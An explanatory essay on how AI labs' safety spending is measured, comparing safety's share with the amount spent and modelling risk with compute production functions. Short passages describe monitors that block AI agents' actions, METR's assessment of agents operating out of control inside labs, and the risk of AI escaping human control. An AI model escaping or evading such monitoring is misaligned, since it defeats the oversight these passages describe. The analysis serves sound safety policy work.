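# Safety Spending at AI Labs: Does the Amount or the Share Matter, and What Happens When Capabilities Spending Grows?

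## What is the difference between safety's share and the amount spent on safety?

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of a lab's money, staff time and computing power goes into making its models more capable, and some goes into making them less likely to cause serious harm, including, at the extreme, a permanent loss of human control over AI. Safety's share is the fraction of a lab's resources that goes to safety, and outside observers often judge labs by it. A lab can rank high on safety's share but low on the amount it spends on safety, or the reverse.

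### What a frontier lab spends on

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of how a lab might divide its computing power among three uses. The first is serving customers, which means running finished models to answer questions, write code and do other paid work. Engineers call this inference. The second is capabilities research, which trains stronger models and tests better methods. The third is safety research, which makes those models less likely to cause harm.

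Real accounts would need more categories than that. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that labs regularly publish how they use their chips, with categories that include misuse classifiers and idle chips. They count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer.

Most capabilities research happens outside the large training run that produces a released model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth of that going to the final training runs for its released models. The rest went to experiments, basic research, generating artificial training data and similar work.

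Studies of safety spending often count compute, meaning computing power, usually in chip-hours or operations, instead of money. One reason is that compute is where most of the money goes. Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI broke down the expenses of three AI companies in 2026. On their figures, compute took about 70 percent of Anthropic's spending in 2025, and 57 and 62 percent at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over parts of the same year. (The Anthropic figure rests on press reports of the company's accounts, so it is rougher than the other two.)

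The uses of compute also compete directly with one another. In a financial filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". An hour of chip time used for safety research is therefore unavailable for serving customers or training a stronger model, which makes the trade-off easy to state.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, give further reasons for counting only compute in their model of competing developers. Doing so keeps the model simple, and a lab can respond to a change in prices more easily by buying chips than by hiring researchers. Experiments have also shown that the performance of neural networks rises predictably with compute. Jensen and his coauthors assume that safety rises with compute in the same way, but acknowledge that far less research supports this. The lack of evidence weakens any count of safety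 compute and the formal results that depend on one.

Counting only compute also leaves out researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and that a lab with chips has nothing worth running without researchers. Two labs with the same safety compute could therefore get quite different amounts of safety research out of it.

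### Share, amount and two imaginary labs

A simple identity connects the share and the amount:

safety spending = safety's share × total spending

The share is safety spending divided by the total on the right, which is the denominator. The identity holds in any unit, as long as both sides use the same one and the total is stated.

If safety's share stays constant while a lab's total spending grows, the amount spent on safety grows too. In Gan's main scenario, a lab's compute doubles every six months, so a lab that holds safety at 5 percent has twice as much safety compute after half a year. Compute for capabilities research also doubles if its share stays constant.

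Two imaginary labs illustrate the difference. Lab A is large and spends a small share of its budget on safety, while Lab B is small and spends a large share. To keep the numbers simple, neither lab serves customers, so the rest of each budget goes to capabilities.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending (units) | 1,000 | 50 |
| Safety's share | 5% | 40% |
| Safety spending | 50 | 20 |
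| Capabilities spending | 950 | 30 |
| Safety spending per 100 units of capabilities spending | 5.3 | 66.7 |

Lab A spends more on safety, but Lab B spends a larger share of its budget on it. Their difference in size makes it hard for either to catch up on the other measure. If Lab B spent its entire budget on safety, it would only match what Lab A already spends. To match Lab B's share, Lab A would have to move 350 units, seven times Lab B's entire budget, from capabilities research to safety.

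### Why the share became popular

Safety's share of spending allows comparison between labs of very different sizes. Ranking labs by the amount they spend on safety would tend to put the largest lab first whatever its safety policy, and dividing by total spending removes that advantage. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in compute in 2025, and that OpenAI has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 budget.

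The share also seems to show a lab's priorities, because managers can choose the split between safety and capabilities more freely than they can choose total spending, which depends on investors, customers and the supply of chips. Pledges and proposals have therefore tended to be fractions. OpenAI promised one safety programme 20 percent of the compute it had secured by 2023, and a group of prominent scientists called in 2024 for at least a third of research budgets to go to safety.

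Another advantage of the share is that outsiders can estimate some version of it without seeing a lab's accounts. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* compares OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by their publications. It collects the title and date of each research output, uses a language model to judge from the title whether the output is about safety, and fits a curve to each company's results over time. This method takes little effort and is repeatable, but it measures publications, and a short blog post counts as much as a project that took a year. Direct figures are beginning to appear. Compute allocation is one of three measurements that Anthropic offers to the public in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

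However, a lab whose managers care a great deal about safety may still do too little safety work to understand its models, or build more dangerous models than its safety work can handle. Whether the share is a good guide to a lab's safety depends on what makes a lab safe, and people disagree about that.

### Three views of what makes a lab safe

A simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) helps show where the disagreement lies. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, which extends up to the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The developer operates safely as long as its frontier stays within its range. Safety progress widens the range, while capability restraint, the willingness and ability to hold back, keeps the frontier within it. Developers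 also need risk evaluation because they don't know exactly where the range ends.

Carlsmith compares AI development to exploring a dark cave with patches of toxic slime on its walls. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress), a weak flashlight for finding it (risk evaluation), and the option of standing still until the way is clear (capability restraint). The model doesn't include safety's share of spending. Linking spending to safety requires a further assumption about how safety work widens the range of capabilities that can be developed safely, and how capabilities work moves the frontier of what AI can do. Three such assumptions are common.

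On one view, safety depends on whether enough safety work gets done in total. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) describes a way of talking about AI safety in which researchers look for a solution to the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and can stop investing once they find it. If the problem is like this, the amount of work needed to solve it doesn't depend on the lab's size. Lab A is then ahead, with 50 units against 20, even though those 50 units are a small share of its budget. But if the solution takes 500 units, neither lab has done enough to solve the problem.

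Others think that safety work has to keep up with capabilities work. Cotton-Barratt calls this paying a safety tax, with something like a constant fraction of resources going to safety indefinitely. On this view, danger grows as the technology becomes more powerful, so precautions that were enough for earlier models are not enough for later ones. Jensen and colleagues include a version of this idea in their equations as a performance penalty, θ, which sets how strongly a rise in a model's performance lowers the safety that a given safety effort achieves. Judged by proportion, Lab B is far ahead, with about 67 units of safety work for every 100 of capabilities work, compared with Lab A's five.

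Cotton-Barratt argues that these two pictures are both special cases of a more general one, in which the safety investment required varies with the power of the technology. How it varies depends on the technology. The required investment could fall to zero after some point because the problem is solved, or it could never fall and be a permanent burden. A fixed share would match the requirement only if the requirement stayed roughly flat. Otherwise, a lab could spend too much on safety at one stage and too little at another.

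The remaining view is that a lab is safe to the extent that it limits its capabilities work. Carlsmith treats restraint as a separate factor from safety progress, and discusses it further in a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence slows safety progress. Much safety research consists of evaluating the dangers of AI systems, and when developers race, AI spends less time at each level of capability, so researchers learn less before the next level arrives. The paper adds that fierce competition pulls people and AI labour away from safety research, which further reduces the total amount done.

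By this standard Lab B is safer, since it spends 30 units on capabilities and Lab A spends 950. But almost all of that gap comes from Lab B's smaller total budget rather than its high safety share. Even if Lab B moved all its safety spending to capabilities, it would spend only 50 units on them, a nineteenth of what Lab A spends.

Lab B looks better both to people who care about safety's share of spending and to people who want capabilities work limited, so the two concerns are easy to confuse. They lead to different judgments when a lab grows. Suppose Lab B doubles its budget to 100 units and keeps safety's share at 40 percent, so that it now spends 40 units on safety and 60 on capabilities. Someone who cares about the total amount of safety work will think the lab has become safer. Someone who cares about the share will see no change, and someone who wants capabilities work limited will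 think the lab has become more dangerous.

### Hazard and elasticity

Comparing these views requires a measure of danger. Formal models of AI risk often use hazard, the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. In Gan's model the catastrophe is a loss of human control over AI from which there is no return. Adding up the hazard over a whole period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of a catastrophe at some point in the period is

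P = 1 − e^(−H)

where e is the constant 2.718… and e^(−H) is the probability of getting through the period safely.

If the hazard is 2 percent a month for 18 months, the cumulative hazard is 18 × 0.02 = 0.36, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.36), or about 30 percent. The probability is below 36 percent because each month's hazard matters only if no catastrophe has happened already.

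The formula also means that halving the hazard reduces the probability of catastrophe by less than half. Gan's main scenario covers a takeoff period, the months between AI that automates engineering work and AI that surpasses top human experts. It assumes a 75 percent probability of catastrophe over 18 months, which is equivalent to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. The 75 percent figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is not an estimate from data. Halving the hazard throughout the period lowers the probability to 50 percent, rather than to 37.5 percent, which is half of 75.

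Gan splits the hazard into state risk and step risk. State risk builds up every month that a model of a given capability is in use, because each month brings new opportunities for something to go wrong. Step risk comes with each gain in capability, however fast the lab makes it. A lab that slows down spends more months at each level, which raises its state risk and leaves its step risk unchanged. But its safety researchers also have more time to build up knowledge, which lowers both risks. Whether slowing down helps on balance therefore depends on how productive the safety research is.

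That productivity is usually expressed as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by one percent. In an equation that Tadepalli takes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, software progress has an elasticity of 0.45 with respect to research compute, so doubling the compute while research labour stays the same raises progress by about 37 percent. If safety research followed the same rule, Lab A would spend two and a half times as much as Lab B (50 units against 20) but make only roughly one and a half times the progress.

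## A share of what? How the choice of total changes the figure

Everything Lab A and Lab B did was either safety work or capabilities work. Real labs also serve customers, do a good deal of work that improves both safety and capability, and can more than double their compute within a year. A lab can therefore accurately report very different safety shares for the same work.

### Anthropic's 6 percent

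Anthropic published an estimate of its safety share on 17 September 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), the company estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI research and development (R&D) compute between 13 and 20 July. That total excludes the compute used to answer customers' questions. If everything else in the R&D total was capabilities work, Anthropic used about 6.4 units of compute on safety for every 100 on capabilities, which is close to the imaginary Lab A (5.3) and far below Lab B (66.7).

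*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic tracks compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same disclosure, includes the company's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so its share of compute doesn't directly show how much effort goes into safety overall.

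Suppose a research department has 100 researchers, of whom 20 work on safety and use one unit of compute each, while the other 80 use four units each. Safety then takes 20 of 340 units, just under 6 percent of the compute, although a fifth of the researchers work on it. Anthropic's figure fits this department, but it fits equally well one where only 6 percent of the researchers work on safety and use as much compute per person as everyone else. An outsider would need a headcount to tell the two apart.

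The figure also covers only eight days, and a lab's use of its chips can change from week to week. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Its staff spent the time strengthening the company's research systems and attacking them to find weaknesses. A safety share measured during those two weeks would probably have been unusually high, partly because OpenAI was doing less of everything else. Anthropic also expects its own numbers to change if labs agree to slow down.

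The dollar amount that the 6 percent represents is changing quickly too. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion. If R&D's share of this spending and safety's share of R&D stayed the same, monthly spending on safety compute more than doubled from the first half to the third quarter.

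### Dividing by all compute

R&D is only one of the things Anthropic buys compute for. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October ahead of a public sale of shares, gives outsiders another way to estimate the split. Gan takes from one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, evidently Anthropic's, that at least 73 percent of compute spending went to something other than paying customers. If all of that 73 percent was R&D, safety's share of all compute was

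0.06 × 0.73 ≈ 0.044, or 4.4 percent.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, so R&D made up about 60 percent of its compute spending. It estimates the company's total expenses that year, including staff, at $9.7 billion.

| Denominator | Source of the split | Safety compute as a share |
|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | Anthropic's own estimate, July 2026 | 6% |
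| All compute | Gan's reading of 2026 accounts | 4.4% |
| All compute | Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 | 3.6% |
| All expenses | Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 | 2.5% |

Only the first row is a figure from Anthropic. The others are illustrations that combine a share from eight days in July 2026 with spending from other periods, and they treat money spent on chips as if it were chip time. The 4.4 percent could be too low, because 73 percent is a minimum, or too high, because some of the compute that doesn't serve customers goes to internal uses other than research. The last row understates safety spending because it leaves out safety researchers' salaries.

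Comparing shares of different totals can reverse a ranking. In Gan's main scenario, a lab uses 5 percent of its compute for safety research, 50 percent for capabilities research and 45 percent for customers. Anthropic's 6 percent for safety is higher than Gan's 5 percent only because it is a share of research compute, while Gan's is a share of all compute. As a share of research compute, safety gets about 9 percent in Gan's scenario (5 out of 55 units), more than Anthropic's 6 percent. Gan's figure is also higher when both are shares of all compute, at 5 percent against 4.4.

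The two shares also change differently when a lab moves or adds compute. Suppose the lab in Gan's scenario moves half of its capabilities compute to serving customers and leaves safety research unchanged. Safety's share of all compute stays at 5 percent, but its share of research compute rises from 9 percent to nearly 17, even though the lab does no more safety research than before. If a lab instead adds chips only to serve more customers, safety's share of research compute stays the same and its share of all compute falls.

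### Which chips belong to a lab

Even "all compute" needs a definition, because frontier labs mostly use chips that other companies own. The main difficulty, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), is that cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own services. An analyst can count the chips behind those sales as the lab's or as the cloud company's, and the choice may change the estimate of a lab's compute by 10 to 25 percent. If a lab spends 5 percent of its compute on safety when those chips are left out, and including them raises its total compute by a quarter, the share falls to 4 percent.

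OpenAI and Anthropic have also kept their accounts differently. Anthropic pays for the chips behind these sales and books all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20 percent of the revenue from such sales and didn't pay for the chips. If safety work were measured as a share of the compute each company pays for, the same amount of work would give Anthropic a lower share than OpenAI. Google DeepMind raises another problem because its parent company supplies its compute. Epoch AI is unsure how much of DeepMind's research supports Google's ordinary business rather than frontier AI.

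The unit of measurement matters too. In 2025 Anthropic reportedly spent about 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute, yet OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic's data centre capacity at the end of the year was roughly three-quarters of its own. Epoch AI treats that number with caution because OpenAI was describing a competitor. It suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or that its chips may be cheaper or less efficient. The unit can also change safety's share of a lab's compute. If a lab gives its safety researchers the older chips, their share will be higher in chip-hours than in operations, because an older chip performs fewer operations per hour.

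### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

OpenAI's best-known commitment was a share of an unusual total, the compute it had secured by the middle of 2023. On 5 July 2023 the company announced Superalignment, a team meant to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024) quotes the announcement, which promised the team 20 percent "of the compute we've secured to date". Because of the words "to date", the promise didn't cover compute that OpenAI acquired later.

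If OpenAI had 100 units of compute when it made the pledge, the pledge covered 20 units. Once its compute has grown tenfold, to 1,000 units, those 20 units are 2 percent of the total. In general, the pledged compute's share of the current total is 20 percent divided by the factor by which compute has grown.

OpenAI's compute has grown almost that much. The company disclosed that it used 0.2 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2023 and 0.6 a year later, and it estimated 1.9 for the end of 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity is 0.04 gigawatts, which is 6.7 percent of the 2024 total and 2.1 percent of the 2025 total. Gigawatts probably understate the decline in the share, because newer chips do more operations with the same power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 4.5-fold during 2025, while its power use grew a little more than threefold. But compute that a company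 has "secured" could include chips it has ordered and not yet received, in which case the base would be larger than 0.2 gigawatts and the decline smaller.

The pledge was also vague about time. According to one person cited by Quartz, OpenAI never settled whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year for four years. The second reading would commit a quarter as much, and by the end of 2025 it would have come to about half a percent of OpenAI's capacity.

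The team didn't last long enough for the growth of OpenAI's compute to matter much. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never fulfilled the commitment. They said OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though the team's compute never came close to 20 percent.

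These sources were anonymous, but there were several of them. Because the pledge was vague, falling short of 20 percent doesn't by itself prove a breach. Under the weaker reading, a team that received 5 percent of the 2023 compute each year would have been on schedule while remaining far below 20 percent. The refused requests are stronger evidence. A team on schedule might still have had some requests refused, but repeated refusals are hard to reconcile with a company trying to hand over a large block of compute.

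### The 20 percent cost of monitoring

OpenAI gave another figure of 20 percent in August 2026, this one for the added compute cost of monitoring its riskiest work. The company introduced the monitoring system alongside its pause in training. Constantin reports that the system adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers, and that OpenAI doesn't plan to bill customers for it.

To turn this overhead into a share of the lab's compute, one has to know how much work the system covers. Let c be the fraction of OpenAI's original compute under monitoring. The monitoring then uses 0.2c, and its share of the new total is

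0.2c / (1 + 0.2c).

Monitoring would take about 17 percent of all compute if the system covered everything (c = 1), and about 2 percent if it covered a tenth of the work. Although both announcements mention 20 percent, the monitoring overhead does not fulfil OpenAI's 2023 pledge, which was for research into controlling future systems rather than for monitoring current ones.

The pledge was a fixed quantity of compute, but spending on monitoring rises with the amount of risky work. A lab that doubles its risky training will spend twice as much on monitoring it. If engineers then find a way to run the same checks on half the chips, that spending will fall with no loss of safety.

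### What counts as safety work

Monitoring raises the question of what a lab counts as safety spending, the numerator of the share. A broad definition covers research into how models work and why they misbehave, as well as a good deal of day-to-day operation.

Anthropic uses one system to check its own AI agents' actions before they happen and block them if necessary. In August 2026 it analysed more than a billion agent decisions and found that the system had blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家. Another system reviews completed work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, of which about 50 go to human reviewers. This monitoring can prevent harm from models already in use, but it does much less to help researchers understand the next model, unless the blocked actions reveal a new kind of misbehaviour. In Gan's model, safety compute matters because it builds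 up knowledge that lowers all later hazard, so most routine monitoring wouldn't count.

Spending on product moderation and security is also hard to categorize. Classifiers that stop customers from using a model to plan a crime also protect the company's reputation, and their cost rises with the number of customers. Security measures that prevent the theft of a dangerous model also protect the lab's trade secrets from competitors. A lab that counts these costs as safety spending can raise its safety share by attracting more customers or guarding its trade secrets better.

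An example from Dean and Larsen puts numbers on these choices. They imagine a company that uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities R&D, 4 percent for R&D with minimal effects on capabilities, and 4 percent for classifiers that check for misuse. Another 21 percent serves customers, and about a tenth of that feeds back into training. The remaining 7 percent is idle. The table below counts the R&D with minimal effects on capabilities as safety research. The last row assumes that a tenth of the capabilities R&D, or 6.4 percent of all compute, also improves safety.

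| Counted as safety | Divided by | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | All compute | 4.0% |
| Safety research | Compute in use, leaving out idle chips | 4.3% |
| Safety research | All R&D | 5.9% |
| Safety research and classifiers | All compute | 8.0% |
| Safety research and classifiers | All R&D and classifiers | 11.1% |
| Safety research, classifiers and dual-use R&D | All R&D and classifiers | 20.0% |

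The company could honestly report 4 percent or 20 percent. The largest single jump in the table comes from the dual-use work.

### Dual use as a matter of degree

Some research makes models both safer and more capable. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind of answers people prefer. This makes models less likely to produce harmful text and also far more useful, which helped turn them into commercial products.

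People have argued for years over whether learning from human feedback is safety research or capabilities research. Some of those who worry about AI risk think the question is badly framed, because in their view most practical alignment techniques both improve the chance that advanced AI turns out well and bring it closer. They judge a technique by the ratio between these two effects. Critics of learning from human feedback can then accept that it is real safety work and still object that it speeds up AI a lot and helps mainly with the kind of alignment that a product needs. It helps much less, they say, with preventing a system smarter than people from escaping control.

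This way of thinking also explains how a lab's safety count can drift upwards without anyone lying. A researcher who joins to work on safety may look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for a project just good enough to defend to friends. The lab will still record those hours as safety work.

The argument is persuasive for individual projects but hard to apply to a lab's accounts. Nobody can reliably measure in advance how much a project will affect safety or capability, and a lab that chose its own weights would have an incentive to pick ones that made it look good. A ratio also ignores size. A project that does a little for safety and very little for capability can have the same ratio as one that does a lot for both.

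Proposals for limiting capabilities work therefore tend to use a simple cut-off and accept that it will misclassify some projects. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that would slow AI progress if governments or companies restricted the activities it covers, that companies couldn't evade by redescribing their work, and that experts could apply without much disagreement. Counting everything a lab does as capabilities work would meet all these requirements. They look for a narrower definition so that labs can use their remaining compute to improve safety and outsiders can still have access to the models, which spreads knowledge of what the models can do. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI.

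This rule suits its purpose, but it would be a poor measure of how much a lab does for safety. It would count all of the dual-use work in the table above as capabilities, including projects whose main benefit is safety. Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. That is reasonable for a limit on compute, but it would be a serious error in a measure of safety effort because, as Anthropic points out, safety research often needs fewer chips.

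### Counting published research

Outsiders can avoid relying on the labs' own definitions by sorting published research themselves. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. It used a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, then rounded that probability to yes or no.

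The results did not match the companies' reputations. Safety's share of publications fell steadily at Anthropic but rose at OpenAI and, slightly, at Google DeepMind. The author concluded that someone who judged OpenAI and Anthropic only by their current output might rank them equally. The estimates are rough, though, and the companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did.

Some of the gap may come from which publications were counted. The count appears to omit many safety results that Anthropic publishes on a separate alignment blog. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work that has little to do with its frontier models, which lowers safety's share of its papers.

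A more serious problem with counting publications is that labs publish very little of the research that makes their frontier models better. They have commercial reasons to keep it secret and fewer reasons to hide safety results. Suppose two labs each complete 10 safety projects and 90 capabilities projects in a year, and both publish all their safety work. If one also publishes 30 capabilities projects, safety makes up 25 percent of its publications. If the other publishes only 10, its figure is 50 percent. The true share is 10 percent at both, but the more secretive lab looks twice as committed to safety. A trend in the published share could likewise come from a change in what a lab is willing to reveal. Publication counts are therefore weak evidence of how labs divide their research.

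### What a lab would have to disclose

Two labs' shares are comparable only if each lab says which total it divided by and which chips that total includes. The labs also need a rule for whether to count idle chips and chips that a cloud company uses to sell their models. Their figures need to cover the same dates, preferably several months, so that a single training run or pause doesn't determine the result.

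Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks explaining how the lab made its estimate, how it converted different kinds of chip into a common unit, and how large the errors might be. The report would also describe perhaps 30 projects that the lab had classed as non-capabilities work, drawn at random with larger projects more likely to appear. The sample addresses the dual-use problem well, because readers could judge for themselves whether the label fits actual projects. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, adds that outside auditors should check such reports and make sure that no compute is missing from them.

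These proposals aim mainly to track and slow capabilities work, so they leave out some of the information needed to compare safety efforts. For that comparison, a lab would need to report research, monitoring, moderation and security separately, with another category for dual-use work. A count of safety researchers would help correct for how little compute some of them use. The lab would also have to publish amounts, in chip-hours or dollars, alongside its percentages.

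## Is a large lab with a small safety share safer than a small lab with a large one?

Lab A spends more on safety than Lab B, but it also builds far more capable models. Which lab is safer depends on how much harder models become to make safe as they get more capable. If capability makes almost no difference, Lab A is safer because it does 50 units of safety work to Lab B's 20. If it makes even a moderate difference, Lab B is safer because Lab A spends about 32 times as much on capabilities. A formula from Jensen and colleagues gives the threshold between these two cases, and most of the risks measured in experiments published so far fall on the side where Lab B is safer.

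### Safety and performance as products of compute

Jensen and colleagues built their model to study how compute prices and subsidies affect safety, but anyone can use its two production functions to compare labs. A lab buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Its performance, p, is

p = B × Xp^β

where Xp is the lab's capabilities spending, counted in compute. The constant B stands for the productivity of its capabilities work. The exponent β is an elasticity: one percent more compute raises performance by β percent. If β is 0.5, a lab has to quadruple its compute to double its performance.

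The lab's safety, s, is

s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

where Xs is safety spending, A is the productivity of safety work, and α is the elasticity of safety with respect to that spending. (The constants A and B have nothing to do with the names of the two labs.) The last factor is the performance penalty: safety falls by θ percent when performance rises by one percent. Jensen and colleagues also allow θ to be zero or negative. They give the example of self-driving cars, which few people will buy unless the cars are both capable and safe.

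The quantity s is the odds that the lab avoids a disaster, meaning the probability of no disaster divided by the probability of a disaster. The probability of avoiding a disaster is therefore s / (1 + s), so odds of 1 mean a 50 percent chance and odds of 4 mean an 80 percent chance.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives safety in terms of spending alone:

s = (A / B^θ) × Xs^α × Xp^(−θβ)

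One percent more safety spending raises the odds by α percent, and one percent more capabilities spending lowers them by θβ percent. Safety's share of spending isn't in the formula. It matters only because it determines the two amounts for a lab of a given size.

### Three views, one parameter

The views of safety that people bring to this question correspond to different values of θ. If θ is 0, capabilities spending drops out and only the amount of safety spending matters. If θβ equals α, the formula reduces to

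s ∝ (Xs / Xp)^α

so only the ratio of safety to capabilities spending matters, and two labs with the same share are equally safe whatever their size. If θβ is greater than α, a lab that grows without changing its share becomes less safe. People who count the total amount of safety work, people who want it to keep pace with capabilities and people who want capabilities work limited could therefore agree on the whole model and disagree only about θ.

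The effect of size follows directly. When a lab multiplies both kinds of spending by c, its odds change by a factor of

c^(α − θβ)

The exponent is positive when θ is below α/β and negative when θ is above it. If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is 1. A lab that doubles in size while keeping its safety share constant then improves its odds by 19 percent if θ is 0.5 and worsens them by 16 percent if θ is 1.5.

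### Lab A against Lab B

Jensen and colleagues don't discuss Labs A and B. The figures below are this author's arithmetic, with the two labs' spending put into the formula. They use α = β = 0.5, as Jensen and colleagues do in one of their illustrations, and give both labs the same constants. Lab A's odds divided by Lab B's are then

(50/20)^0.5 × (950/30)^(−0.5θ) ≈ 1.58 × 5.63^(−θ)

| θ | Lab A's odds relative to Lab B's | Effect of Lab A's larger size | Effect of its lower share | Share Lab A would need to match Lab B |
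|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.58 | 4.47 | 0.35 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2.11 | 0.32 | 11% |
| 1 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 40% |
| 1.5 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 68% |

The total is the product of the two middle columns. The size column compares Lab B with a lab 20 times as large that also spends 40 percent on safety. The share column shows the effect of then cutting the larger lab's share to 5 percent, which makes it Lab A. The low share reduces Lab A's odds by 65 to 75 percent at every value of θ. Its size raises its odds a great deal when θ is low, makes no difference when θ is 1, and lowers them when θ is above 1.

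The labs are equally safe when θ is about 0.27. At θ = 1, Lab A's odds of avoiding a disaster are a little more than a quarter of Lab B's, so if disasters are rare, Lab A is about 3.6 times as likely as Lab B to cause one.

The tipping point doesn't depend on setting α and β to 0.5. A lab that wants to keep its odds unchanged while its capabilities spending grows must raise its safety spending in proportion to

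Xp^(θβ/α)

Lab A is safer if and only if the exponent θβ/α is below about 0.27, whatever the separate values of the three parameters. This means that a doubling of capabilities spending must call for less than about 20 percent more safety spending. The condition is demanding because Lab A has only 2.5 times as much safety spending as the small lab but nearly 32 times as much capabilities spending. A large lab with a 20 percent safety share would meet it far more easily.

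### One winner or several sources of danger

The comparison so far assumes that each lab is the only one. When both exist, the chance of avoiding disaster altogether depends on how their risks combine, and Jensen and colleagues consider two possibilities.

Perhaps only the lab that wins the race can cause a disaster. Each lab's safety then counts in proportion to its chance of winning, which the model sets equal to its share of the labs' combined performance. Take θ = 1, with both constants equal to 1. Lab A's performance is √950, or 30.8, and Lab B's is √30, or 5.5, so Lab B wins with a probability of about 15 percent. Lab A has an 18.7 percent chance of avoiding disaster if it wins (its odds are √(50/950), or 0.23). Lab B has a 44.9 percent chance (odds of √(20/30), or 0.82). Overall, the chance of no disaster is

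0.849 × 0.187 + 0.151 × 0.449 ≈ 0.23

Alternatively, each lab may be a separate source of disaster. Both then have to avoid one, and if their risks are independent the probabilities multiply:

0.187 × 0.449 ≈ 0.08

These low percentages come from setting the constants to 1, which is arbitrary. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with safety work ten times as productive at both labs.

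| | Chance of no disaster, A = 1 | Chance of no disaster, A = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A alone | 19% | 70% |
| Lab B alone | 45% | 89% |
| Both labs, only the winner can cause a disaster | 23% | 73% |
| Both labs, each a separate source | 8% | 62% |

If Lab A already exists and only the winner matters, adding Lab B raises overall safety because Lab B sometimes wins instead. If each lab is a separate source of risk, adding Lab B lowers overall safety, as would adding any lab that isn't perfectly safe. Both results assume that Lab A's spending stays fixed, although a real lab might react to a new competitor. They also leave out any safety knowledge that Lab B shares.

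The winner-only assumption comes from a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. In that model, the race ends when one competitor develops transformative AI, and whether disaster follows depends only on the winner's safety level. The assumption makes sense if the danger comes only from the first such system and nobody else builds one afterwards.

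In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) instead assumes that a catastrophe at any lab would destroy what every lab hoped to gain. The main model divides a fixed total hazard among the labs, so adding a lab doesn't by itself increase the danger. In a variant where each lab brings its own fixed hazard, total risk rises as labs join, even though each may do less capabilities research.

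Current practice looks more like a world of separate sources of danger. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, ran a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents might operate out of control inside the companies that build them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed all four as possible sources of danger, regardless of which might win a race.

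But multiplying the probabilities probably exaggerates the danger from a second lab. Labs train similar models with similar methods, so a flaw in those methods could make both fail, and a sound method could protect both. If Lab B failed only in cases where Lab A failed too, the chance of no disaster would be 19 percent, the same as with Lab A alone, rather than 8 percent.

### How much harder does capability make safety?

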